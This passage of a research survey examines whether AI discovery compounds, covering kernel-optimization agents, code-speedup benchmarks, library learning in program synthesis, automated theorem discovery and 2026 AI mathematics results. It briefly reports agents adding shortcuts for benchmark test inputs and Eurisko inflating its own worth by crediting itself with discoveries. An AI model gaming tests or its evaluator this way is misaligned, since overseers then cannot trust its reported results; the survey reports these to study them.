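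These tests gave the models little time to experiment. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) let five agents spend 6,900 hours on 132 operations from 11 real models, and three of the agents took a median of 6 to 12 hours per operation. Four agents produced kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as expert-written production kernels, far better than the single attempts. In complete models, however, the best average speed-up was 1.25 times, and language models stayed within 6% of their original speed. Only 22 of 110 sets of kernels worked without changes.

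Oliaro and colleagues also tested whether kernels could build on one another. The agents had written 71 faster kernels for whole layers, but 26 gave wrong answers when combined with the agents' own kernels for smaller operations, leaving 45 that worked. When the agents rewrote the layer kernels on top of the finished smaller ones, 80 worked. This is not far above the original 71, so the benefit was mostly better compatibility. In complete models, building in sequence raised one agent's speed-up from 1.15 to 1.25 and another's from 0.96 to 1.10, while the best agent's overall score fell from 1.11 to 1.03.

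Human guidance still helped in a 2026 contest to write kernels for Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* that their agents did better on the contest's operations when experts suggested optimizations and supplied good reference code than when the agents worked alone.

### Surface-level speed-ups in ordinary software

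Three benchmarks from 2025 test whether agents can speed up existing programs. AlgoTune has 154 tasks in mathematics and computing, such as compressing a file. According to Epoch AI, agents edit, time and test their code within a fixed budget, and their score is the harmonic mean of their speed-ups over established libraries. The first agents averaged a 1.72-fold speed-up. AlgoTune reports that these agents made surface-level improvements and failed to find new algorithms. One of the largest speed-ups, 142-fold, came from replacing plain Python with calls to a standard matrix library.

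GSO and SWE-fficiency take real improvements that programmers made to public software and compare each agent's version with the expert's. In Shetty, Jain and colleagues' *GSO* (2025), the best model matched the expert on fewer than 5% of 102 tasks. Agents often changed compiler settings or added shortcuts for the test input. With one model, eight separate attempts of 50 steps solved 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 2.0% for a single attempt of 400 steps, and returns diminished beyond eight attempts. In *EdgeBench*, a continuous run did better than separate attempts. The results may differ because the older models in *GSO* made poor use of extra steps.

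*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar habits among agents on 498 tasks. In one task from the data library pandas, the expert made the program 20.5 times as fast by avoiding a slow conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data without missing values, which made it 2.3 times as fast. Agents tended to stop after the first measurable gain, well before their limit of 100 actions. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited.

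Newer models have weakened this picture. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best GSO score to 41%. SWE-fficiency scores look much lower. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.225 of the expert's speed-up and MiniMax M3 at 0.348 in June 2026. But the benchmark uses a harmonic mean, which weights the worst tasks very heavily. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum score of 0.001 on the last would score 0.33. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem. On the median task, Claude Opus 4.6 was about level with the expert.

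Chen and colleagues also pooled ten public submissions per benchmark on 450 tasks whose speed-ups persisted across different machines. At least one submission matched the expert on 384. On the other 66, the best attempt typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speed-up, and in 32 cases it used the same general type of optimization as the expert. The remaining gap therefore seems to come more from incomplete execution than from missing the idea. Picking the best of ten favors the agents, though, and newer models may have seen some of the experts' public code during training.

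Some of the agents' gains come from changing the algorithm rather than from caches or compiler settings. Chen and colleagues classify the expert's change as algorithmic in 31 of those 66 tasks, and the best attempt made the same type of change in 21 of the 31. But such a change can be a switch to a well-known method, so an agent could match the experts on every task without inventing an algorithm.

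## Reuse of earlier discoveries: program synthesis

An agent that speeds up a program by switching to a well-known method is reusing a human discovery. In program synthesis, researchers have tried to build systems that reuse their own discoveries, by keeping a library of useful parts from the programs they find and building later programs from those parts. Returns compound only if the library reduces the compute needed to find later programs. Researchers can test this by counting how often a system reuses a stored part, and by comparing runs with and without the library that use the same amount of compute.

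### Why enumeration needs a library

In programming by example, a user gives a few inputs with the desired outputs, and the system searches for a program that reproduces them. The best-known product is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013. If a user types "A.T." next to "Alan Turing", FlashFill infers a rule and writes "G.H." next to "Grace Hopper". Sumit Gulwani designed a small language for FlashFill, with operations such as extracting and joining pieces of text, and a search method suited to it. Limiting the search to this language made it fast enough for a spreadsheet, but FlashFill cannot write programs that the language cannot express.

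Enumerative synthesis is more general and much slower. It tries programs one after another, usually starting with the shortest. If a language has 20 built-in operations, called primitives, and the solution takes eight choices among them, there are 20⁸, or about 26 billion, such programs. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) ran an enumerator for 24 hours per task, testing up to 400 million programs. At that rate, testing 26 billion would take about 64 days.

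Suppose a library supplies one new function that shortens the solution to five choices. With 21 options per choice, there are 21⁵ (about 4 million) programs, which take 15 minutes to search. But a function that doesn't help with a task slows the search, because eight choices among 21 options give 38 billion programs, 48% more than before. A large library can also cancel the benefit of a shorter solution. With 100 added functions, the five-choice search covers 25 billion programs, nearly as many as the original search.

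In general, the search work grows as b^d, where the depth d is the program's length and the breadth b is the number of plausible options at each step. A library reduces depth but increases breadth, so it has to contain functions that many tasks need.

### DreamCoder's cycle

DreamCoder addresses both parts of this formula in a repeating cycle. It first tries to solve a set of training tasks by enumeration. It then looks for fragments that its solutions have in common and adds them to the library as new functions. Its criterion is compression, meaning that it chooses the library L that minimizes

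$$\text{size}(L) + \sum_{x} \text{size}(\rho_x \text{ rewritten with } L)$$

where ρ_x is the solution to task x. A function that only one task needs makes the library longer and saves little elsewhere. In the last step, DreamCoder trains a neural network to predict which functions a task is likely to need, which reduces the breadth of the next search. There are only 100 to 200 training tasks, so the network also practices on problems made from random combinations of library functions.

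DreamCoder's discoveries built on one another. In list processing, it learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. Its sorting program has five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. Written in the original primitives, it has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

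On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. In drawing and in building block towers, it learned to solve nearly all held-out tasks, while no version without the library or the neural network solved more than 60%. These are compounding returns in the strict sense, but solve rates leveled off within 20 cycles, about a day's computing on 20 to 100 processors. Where the rate was near 100%, it had little room to rise because few test problems remained unsolved.

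### Stitch and LILO

Finding common fragments took DreamCoder a lot of computation, because it rewrote each program in a huge number of equivalent ways to expose shared parts. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, which builds the shared function directly. Given the formulas 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)), Stitch might start with "3 + something", which occurs in all three, and refine it to "3 + a × b". Filling in a gap can only reduce the number of places where a fragment fits, so Stitch can calculate a limit on how much any refinement could shorten the programs and drop fragments that cannot beat the best one so far. In tests, it was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's method and compressed programs about as well or better. The tests measured only compression, and functions that compress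 existing programs don't necessarily help to solve new tasks.

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combined Stitch with a language model, OpenAI's Codex. Codex proposes programs, an enumerator searches for others, Stitch extracts common functions, and a language model names and describes those functions. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The version of DreamCoder in the table also uses Stitch and task descriptions.

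| System | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and enumeration | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model and library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO (all three) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Comparing the last row with the third shows the library's effect. It added less than one point in two fields and 11 in drawing, where LILO's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points) that the gain is uncertain. Without enumeration, the language model did worse with the library than without it. It did worse still when the library's functions had labels such as "fn_42" instead of names, and its string-editing score fell to 53.2%.

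The same libraries greatly helped a plain enumerator. Grand and colleagues froze them and ran a timed search without a language model. The search solved 22.0%, 29.1% and 0.9% of the tasks in the three fields with only the original primitives, and 64.3%, 92.6% and 41.1% with LILO's library. The enumerator had no prior knowledge to draw on, unlike Codex, which could already write a text pattern for a vowel.

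### Counting reuse

Later systems replaced the enumerator with a language model that wrote, stored and retrieved its own tools. Several papers reported higher accuracy and attributed this to the systems' libraries. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked two of these systems by counting how often tools were reused. A tool that appears in n + 1 solutions has been reused n times, since the first appearance doesn't count as reuse.

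LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs of competition problems and stores lemmas, small theorems that help prove larger ones. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 were among the inputs to its successful attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. Counting any repeated lemma name raises that last total to six. TroVE, which writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions, ended with 15 learned functions. Over 3,201 questions, it reused a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice in correct solutions.

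A lemma might still help as an example to imitate. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing anything between problems, and it solved one fewer problem out of 12. In a larger follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) measured how closely proofs resembled the lemmas in their prompts. They found that single proofs often adapted a lemma, but found no sign that different proofs adapted the same one.

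The reported gains came from extra computation. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler method without a library, and 14 times as much with one reasoning model. With equal computation, the simpler method did as well or better. With GPT-4o-mini, it proved 35.9% of the problems, while LEGO-Prover proved 17.5%. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found the same for TroVE. Its developers had reported 20% accuracy for TroVE and 12% for direct programming. When given the same 15 model calls per question as TroVE, direct programming reached 24%. TroVE reached 25% after Sesterhenn and colleagues fixed an error in its code, but the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

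These results don't prove that language models can't build libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied, and that standard Python libraries already covered what the questions had in common.

### Libraries with measured reuse

Software verification is a better place to look for reuse, because proofs about programs are long and existing libraries are thin. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, takes over 200,000 lines for about 7,500 lines of code. In *VeriBase*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and verify thousands of small programs in the proof language Lean. Their system then generalized the solutions and merged them into a library of 4,848 functions and theorems. For example, it turned a function that sorts numbers by their last digit into one that sorts anything by any property, and changed the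 function's theorems to match.

On three benchmarks with three language models, this library raised the average success rate from 63.0% to 73.0% within the same 30-minute limit per task. A second library, built from tasks similar to the test tasks, raised it to 78.5%. Of 661 successful solutions with both libraries, 173 cited a library theorem by its full name and 117 cited library code. These counts are minimums because they omit abbreviated references, and they are far higher than the reuse found in LEGO-Prover or TroVE.

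Most of the benefit came from editing the library. In one test, the success rate was 69% without a library, 72% when the model could look up old solutions in their original form, and 85% with the edited library. Unhelpful entries make a library less useful, as in the enumeration example. When Zhang and colleagues included all the generalized candidates that met a minimum frequency, without merging or selecting them, the library was almost three times as large and the success rate fell to 65%.

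Returns also diminished as the library grew. Zhang and colleagues built versions of the library from 100, 500 and all 4,191 of the tasks they had set aside for this purpose. The largest version solved the most new tasks, but speed improved little beyond 500 tasks. Most programs handle lists, text and whole numbers in a limited number of ways, so the common functions enter the library early and later additions are more specialized.

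A library also has to repay its cost. If building it costs B, and it lowers the cost per task from C₀ to C₁, it breaks even after N tasks, where

$$N = \frac{B}{C_0 - C_1}$$

The general library cost about $431. Its largest average saving in model fees was 23 cents per task, so recovering the cost at that rate would take about 1,900 tasks. With the cheapest of the three models, the library increased fees, and its only benefits were saving time and solving more tasks.

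DreamProver applies a cycle like DreamCoder's to mathematical theorems. It keeps a library of fewer than 100 lemmas, discarding the least used. In *DreamProver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the system with Hilbert, which breaks a theorem into smaller steps but keeps no library. With the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DreamProver proved 181 of 303 test theorems and Hilbert proved 136. DreamProver also used 48% fewer tokens on average, so extra computation during the test cannot explain its lead. But the two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lemmas contributed.

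### Storing discoveries in the model

A system can also store what it learns in the model's weights instead of a list of functions. SOAR, described in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025), does this on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For each puzzle, SOAR's language model writes 3,000 Python programs and then tries 3,000 times to repair promising ones. The system trains the model on the results and repeats the process. Failed programs are useful too, because a program that produces the wrong grids correctly solves a different puzzle, one with those grids as its answers.

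With search alone, a model with 7 billion weights solved 14.25% of the test puzzles, and its score levelled off after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. After training it solved 36.25%, and a vote among five trained models reached 52%. Training raised the level at which search plateaued, and the improvement held when Pourcel and colleagues compared runs by total computation. In the terms used here, this is closer to recursion than to reuse, because earlier discoveries improved the proposer itself.

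The gains shrank over successive rounds, and Pourcel and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety in the solutions is one cause. Much of the small model's improvement came from other models' programs. It scored 19.9% when it learned only from its own programs and 33.0% when it learned from those of all five models.

Explicit libraries have had some success on the same puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a DreamCoder-inspired synthesizer that uses a language model and solved 77.1%, at about $2.56 per puzzle. Another system solved 79.6% by evolving plain-English instructions instead of programs, so a high score did not require a program library.

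### Human code as the shared library

By 2020, according to Ellis and colleagues, FlashFill and other specialized programs were at the ceiling on the newest text-editing problems in the synthesis competition, which left FlashFill little to gain within its narrow space. For broader tasks, language models overtook enumeration. Without a learned library, Codex beat DreamCoder by 32 points on string editing. Sesterhenn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Ellis in which repeated sampling from a fine-tuned language model clearly outperformed LILO and another library-learning system.

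One explanation is that language models learn their library from human code. Programmers have spent decades doing what DreamCoder's compression step does, finding common operations, naming them and publishing them. This would explain why names mattered so much in LILO and why TroVE gained nothing from a function that tests for primes.

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, looked for such shared parts inside language models. They measured how a model's internal values differ between requests for two functions, such as adding a number's digits and multiplying them, and averaged this difference over several programming languages. They then asked for the first function in a language left out of the average, and added the averaged difference to the model's internal values. In most trials, the model wrote the second function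 instead, in the requested language. So the model seems to store what a program does separately from the language it is written in, and to combine the two. The main tests covered only four functions. The tests failed on Pythia, a model with little training on code, but Pythia is also older and weaker than the others.

A model trained on human code starts with a large library, but searching with the model adds to that library only if someone retrains the model, as in SOAR, or stores the results, as in VeriBase. In one VeriBase test, Zhang and colleagues compared a library built by search with one written by people. They took proof tasks from existing software projects and removed the supporting theorems that people had written. One model, GLM 5.2, solved 62% of the tasks without those theorems and 84% with them. When it instead used a library that VeriBase had built from 183 other tasks in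 the benchmark, for about $19, it solved 81%.

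## Choosing what to look for: automated theorem discovery

People supply the tasks for program synthesis, whether these are spreadsheet examples, colored grids or statements to prove. Automated theorem discovery also has to find the statement. Let V(s, p) be 1 if a proof checker accepts p as a proof of the statement s, and 0 otherwise. A prover receives s and searches for p. A discovery program has the larger task

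$$\max_{s \in S} W(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s,p) = 1 \text{ for some proof } p \text{ within reach}$$

where S is the set of statements it can express and W(s) is how much s is worth knowing. The choice of problem is the part of the search that picks s. Only V has an exact evaluator, and truth alone is a poor guide, because a program could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever.

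### AM

Douglas Lenat's AM, the subject of his 1976 thesis at Stanford, was the first well-known attempt at automated theorem discovery. It started with about 115 concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging concepts and making new ones. Each concept had slots for its definition, examples, generalizations and estimated worth. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and did the one with the best-rated reasons first.

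AM reached whole numbers by first testing random pairs of lists for equality. Few pairs passed, and one of AM's heuristics was to generalize any condition that is rarely true. The program for equality checked that the first items of two lists matched, then did the same for the rest. AM generalized equality by deleting the check on the first items, which left a program that tests only whether two lists have the same length. It then made one standard list for each length and used these lists as numbers. It went on to addition, multiplication and divisors. Another heuristic, to look at extreme cases, led it to numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorization. It had no prover, so it based its conjectures on examples.

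AM produced a few hundred concepts, about half of which Lenat judged reasonable, and then stopped finding good ones. His first explanation was that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers, and that AM could not write new heuristics.

Lenat and John Seely Brown offered a deeper explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM created new concepts by making small changes to short programs in Lisp, a programming language. Because the programs were short and Lisp has close ties to mathematics, many of these changes produced meaningful concepts. Small changes to longer programs rarely did. If each part of a definition has ten possible replacements, a five-part definition has 50 one-step variants, which are quick to try. If a useful variant of a 50-part definition needs three changes at once, there are almost 20 million variants to search.

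Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna criticized AM in the same journal that year. They found that Lenat's descriptions of the program were inconsistent and too vague for anyone to repeat the work. AM's step from lists of equal length to numbers seemed to depend on a rule written for that purpose. The user could also raise a concept's priority by naming it, so Lenat himself may have made some of the judgments about which concepts were worthwhile. The two papers agree that much of AM's success came from what Lenat had put in, either through his choice of Lisp or through specific rules.

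### Eurisko

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same form as concepts so that heuristics could change other heuristics, an early attempt at recursion. At first each heuristic was a large block of Lisp, and changing it usually produced nonsense. After Lenat divided each heuristic into many small slots, more of the changes made sense.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a naval war game set in space. Its fleet of many small, slow, heavily armored ships won a national tournament in 1981, and a different fleet won in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat reviewed the results between runs and removed bad ideas. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%.

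Eurisko's heuristics could also exploit its evaluator. One new heuristic reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of those responsible for valuable discoveries. Lenat published examples of useful new heuristics but no comparison of searches with and without them, so there is little evidence that one round of revision made the next more productive. He concluded that discovery must start from a large store of knowledge, and spent the following decades building one by hand.

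### Conjecture generators

Later systems worked in narrower fields and used more explicit substitutes for W. Siemion Fajtlowicz began one of them, Graffiti, in the mid-1980s. It makes conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One conjecture was that the average distance between points is never more than the largest number of points with no line between any two. Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

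Graffiti's main test of worth applies to conjectures of the form u(G) ≤ f(G), where u is the property of interest and f is a formula built from other properties. A new conjecture has to hold for every graph G in a stored collection, and for at least one of them it has to satisfy

$$f(G) < \min_i f_i(G)$$

where the f_i are the bounds already accepted. It must therefore say something new about at least one known graph. Once the best bound equals u(G) for every stored graph, no further conjecture can pass and the search is over. It can resume when a mathematician finds a counterexample and adds it to the collection. Graffiti produced hundreds of conjectures and prompted dozens of papers over the years, but it relied on people to disprove the false ones.

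Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, combined known concepts using about ten general rules and sent the resulting conjectures to a prover. It rated concepts by measures such as novelty and simplicity. Its best-known concept is the refactorable number, whose number of divisors is one of its divisors. For example, 8 has four divisors, and 4 divides 8. Two mathematicians had already defined these numbers under a different name in 1990. HR also produced the conjecture that odd refactorable numbers are perfect squares. This is true because an odd number has only odd divisors, so the number of divisors, being one of them, must be odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. About 20 of HR's number sequences entered the standard encyclopedia of such sequences.

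The Ramanujan Machine, which a group at the Technion in Israel described in *Nature* in 2021, searches for formulas for constants such as e and π. One of its finds is

$$\frac{e}{e-2} = 4 - \cfrac{1}{5 - \cfrac{2}{6 - \cfrac{3}{7 - \cdots}}}$$

The program calculates many expressions of each kind to a few digits, looks for matches, then checks the matches to many more digits. With a million expressions on each side, there are 10¹² pairs, and about 100 would agree in the first ten digits by chance. At 50 digits, practically none would, so the extra digits serve as a held-out test. Mathematicians soon proved some of the formulas and recognized others as known. In 2024, the group reported a common structure behind many of them. This structure is more valuable than another formula, but it makes further formulas in the same family less surprising.

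### A prover with a human question

The most famous early machine proof answered a question that a person had posed. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1980s Steve Winker showed that deriving any one of a few simpler conditions from these equations would be enough to prove that they are. William McCune's prover EQP derived one in October 1996, after about eight days of computing. Similar provers later settled other questions in algebra, mostly ones that can be stated in a few short equations. The provers could not judge which questions were worth asking, so people continued to supply the questions.

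### The results of 2026

Language models greatly enlarged the range of human questions that a machine could answer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. The tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi). On October 6 the company released papers on 372 more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these problems were fully solved and another 27% had solutions to special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total cost per result was about $1,000 to $11,000.

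Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture, from 1991, says roughly that a wave can focus very sharply only for brief moments. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The general result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which people had proved in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day, and released both on October 26 in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, and the Lean version runs to 17 million lines, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

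Google DeepMind's main result was in number theory. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. The class group measures the extent of the failure. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that in imaginary quadratic fields, for any odd prime ℓ, the number of class group elements that give the identity when ℓ copies are combined should average exactly 2. Mathematicians had known this for ℓ = 3 since 1971 but had not proved it for any other odd prime. On December 2 Google DeepMind posted a proof for ℓ = 5. Its agents generated the arguments in collaboration with the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026).

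### Counting the solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any one year was four. Of the top 300, 95 were resolved in 2026. AI contributed to 88 of these, and people solved the other seven without it, according to *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026).

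An older estimate gives a similar baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found a half-life of about 100 years, so about 0.7% of the open ones are resolved each year. For 100 problems, that means 0.7 solutions a year, compared with at most 0.9 based on the count for 1992 to 2025. The recent rate, 64 a year, is at least 70 times as high as either.

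A ranking by mentions doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the results, but it favors old problems with well-known names. It also counts problems rather than discoveries, and one proof can settle several problems, as the local smoothing proof did. The jump is still large when language models rank the problems by importance. The October release alone had apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems they judged most important, according to Leech and colleagues. Counterexamples to false conjectures made up only about a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

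The count is strong evidence that the pace of solutions rose, but much weaker evidence of compounding, because effort and the models changed at the same time. Nobody had previously tried 4,000 open problems at once, and the models improved through training. The count gives no sign that solving one problem helped with the next. Six months is also too short to distinguish a single large jump from the start of continuing acceleration.

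### The Fourier transform reaches a proved limit

Some of the solved problems concern algorithms, and one illustrates complete saturation. Computing a Fourier transform of N samples directly takes about N² operations, while the fast Fourier transform of 1965 takes about N log N. Researchers had long wondered whether the logarithm was necessary. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that one of OpenAI's October papers lowered the logarithm's exponent from 1 to about 0.9999999999999.

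Another paper followed on November 24, and *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains it. The November paper uses linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The best circuit needs at least a constant times N√(log N) operations, and N(log N)^(1/2+ε) are enough for any positive ε. The table applies these growth rates to 2²⁰ (about a million) samples, ignoring constant factors.

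| Method or limit | Order of growth | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | N² | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform (1965) | N log N | 21.0 million |
| October 2026 | N (log N)^0.9999999999999 | 21.0 million |
| Proved optimum (November 2026) | N √(log N) | 4.7 million |

At this size, the 1965 algorithm cut the work about 52,000-fold. Improvements since then and any that later searches might find can together cut it by at most another factor of about 4.5.

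Earlier lower bounds needed extra assumptions, such as Jacques Morgenstern's in 1973 that no weight is larger than one. The new proof allows any weights. It shows that if a much smaller circuit existed, the transform would be the sum of a matrix with few independent rows and a matrix with few nonzero entries, which is impossible. A plateau in a returns curve can mean that the search is weak or the search space is too narrow. The proof rules out both explanations here because it covers every linear circuit.

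The limit applies only to this way of counting operations. The circuit model does not include memory access, so autotuners such as FFTW can still find faster code for a new chip. The constant factors in the new method may also be too large for practical use.

Integer multiplication is at an earlier stage. Until October the best algorithm, designed by Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven, took about n log n steps for n-digit numbers, and most experts thought this was optimal. OpenAI's new algorithm builds directly on theirs and is only slightly faster, but it reopened a question that had seemed nearly closed. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) proposes the name "exponent of integer multiplication" for the new unknown, the lowest power of the logarithm that any algorithm can achieve.

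### A shrinking stock or a growing one

On one reading of the 2026 wave, there is a stock of problems within reach of known methods, and each stronger model uses up more of it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had a similar idea when he put Paul Erdős's problems online, hoping that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave a difficult core (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Tao (2026) argues that people are now mining good problems in a non-renewable way.

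The supply of problems is enormous if quality does not matter. dlscience (2026) collected 890 conjectures from papers posted in about six weeks, or more than 7,000 a year at that rate. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* is a much larger list. Tao compares this to a country short of drinking water beside an ocean. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of π, for example, but people would probably learn nothing from the answer.

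The other reading is that solved problems make new ones reachable, and the October release has examples. Its proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the release, according to Leech and colleagues. Four other papers cite its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The Fourier lower bound uses a framework from a companion paper on matrix multiplication. Hundreds of papers had based their conclusions about how hard various problems are on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's models disproved it, so researchers now have to ask how much faster those problems can be solved.

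These cases do show reuse, but the first reading explains more of the results so far. Almost all of the 372 results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Most therefore seem to be separate successes by a strong model, with little chance to build on one another. In August, Understanding AI reported that OpenAI had tried the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, without success. A different company's model settled the hypothesis in November. This is consistent with a stock of problems that each new model can reach further into, though it is only one case.

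If progress depends mainly on the stock of existing open problems, solutions in 2027 should come in bursts after new models appear, and a given model should find fewer and fewer between releases. Famous problems should become scarce. If progress comes to depend mainly on reusing earlier results, the pace should not slow between releases, and more of the solutions should concern problems first posed in 2026 or 2027 and cite other AI-generated results.

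A fall in the number of problems solved from the original top 100 would not show whether returns are compounding or saturating, because only 68 are left and, at 32 every six months, they would run out in about 13 months. A better test would give one fixed model a set of unsolved problems and compare how many it solves for the same money with and without access to the results of 2026. The same test exposed the weak libraries in program synthesis.

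### Who chooses the problems

People still choose most of the problems, directly or through lists they have compiled. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out what they meant before anyone could try to solve them. In *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, Faisal (2026) reports that the only human involvement in six papers Google posted on November 25 was writing the initial prompt.

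A model can prove an important theorem without its developers realizing it is important. In a November paper on matrix multiplication, an OpenAI model also proved that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a constant number of steps per item, in a standard model of computer circuits. It was the first bound of its kind for such a problem, and researchers had wanted one since the 1970s. The model proved it only as a step toward something else. Nobody at OpenAI noticed its importance, but two outside mathematicians did after publication, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*.

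Language models are now also used to judge worth. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), the ranking behind the figure of 90 solved problems, has models compare problems two at a time on criteria such as fame, scientific impact and reach across fields. These criteria are a far richer substitute for W than Graffiti's inequality or HR's measures of novelty. But because the models were trained on human writing and fame is one of the criteria, the ranking probably favors problems that mathematicians already value. A discovery program would also have to recognize good questions that are not yet famous.

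## What the search adds to the model: evolving programs with language models

Once people have chosen a problem and written an exact evaluator for it, a language model can either write many independent answers or work inside a search that feeds earlier answers back to it. A record set by such a search does not by itself show what the search contributed, because the same model might have reached the same result by independent sampling.

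Let Q(π, m, P, B) be the expected true quality of the best program when search strategy π uses model m on problem statement P with budget B. The problem statement covers the search space, the evaluator and any hints. If higher quality is better, the contribution of the search is

$$C = \frac{Q(\pi, m, P, B)}{Q(\pi_0, m, P, B)}$$

where π₀ is independent sampling. If C is 1, feedback from earlier programs gained nothing. Changing only m, P or B gives the gain from a better proposer, a better problem statement or a longer search.

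### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2023, evolves one short function inside a program written by people, using the kind of loop that Cheng and colleagues describe. It stores earlier versions in groups called islands, which evolve separately so that one early idea does not take over. From time to time, it empties the worst islands and restarts them with programs from the better ones.

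Its best-known result is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, three positions wide in each direction, with no three points in a line. The previous record was 496. Such results took many attempts. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports that a related construction took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the loop to whole files. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks one stored program as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background material. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program and stores it with its scores. It uses small tests first and larger ones only if the program does well. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick edits, and the stronger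 Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones.

AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code, compared with 10 to 20 for FunSearch, and needs only thousands of samples, while FunSearch used millions. It also does better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

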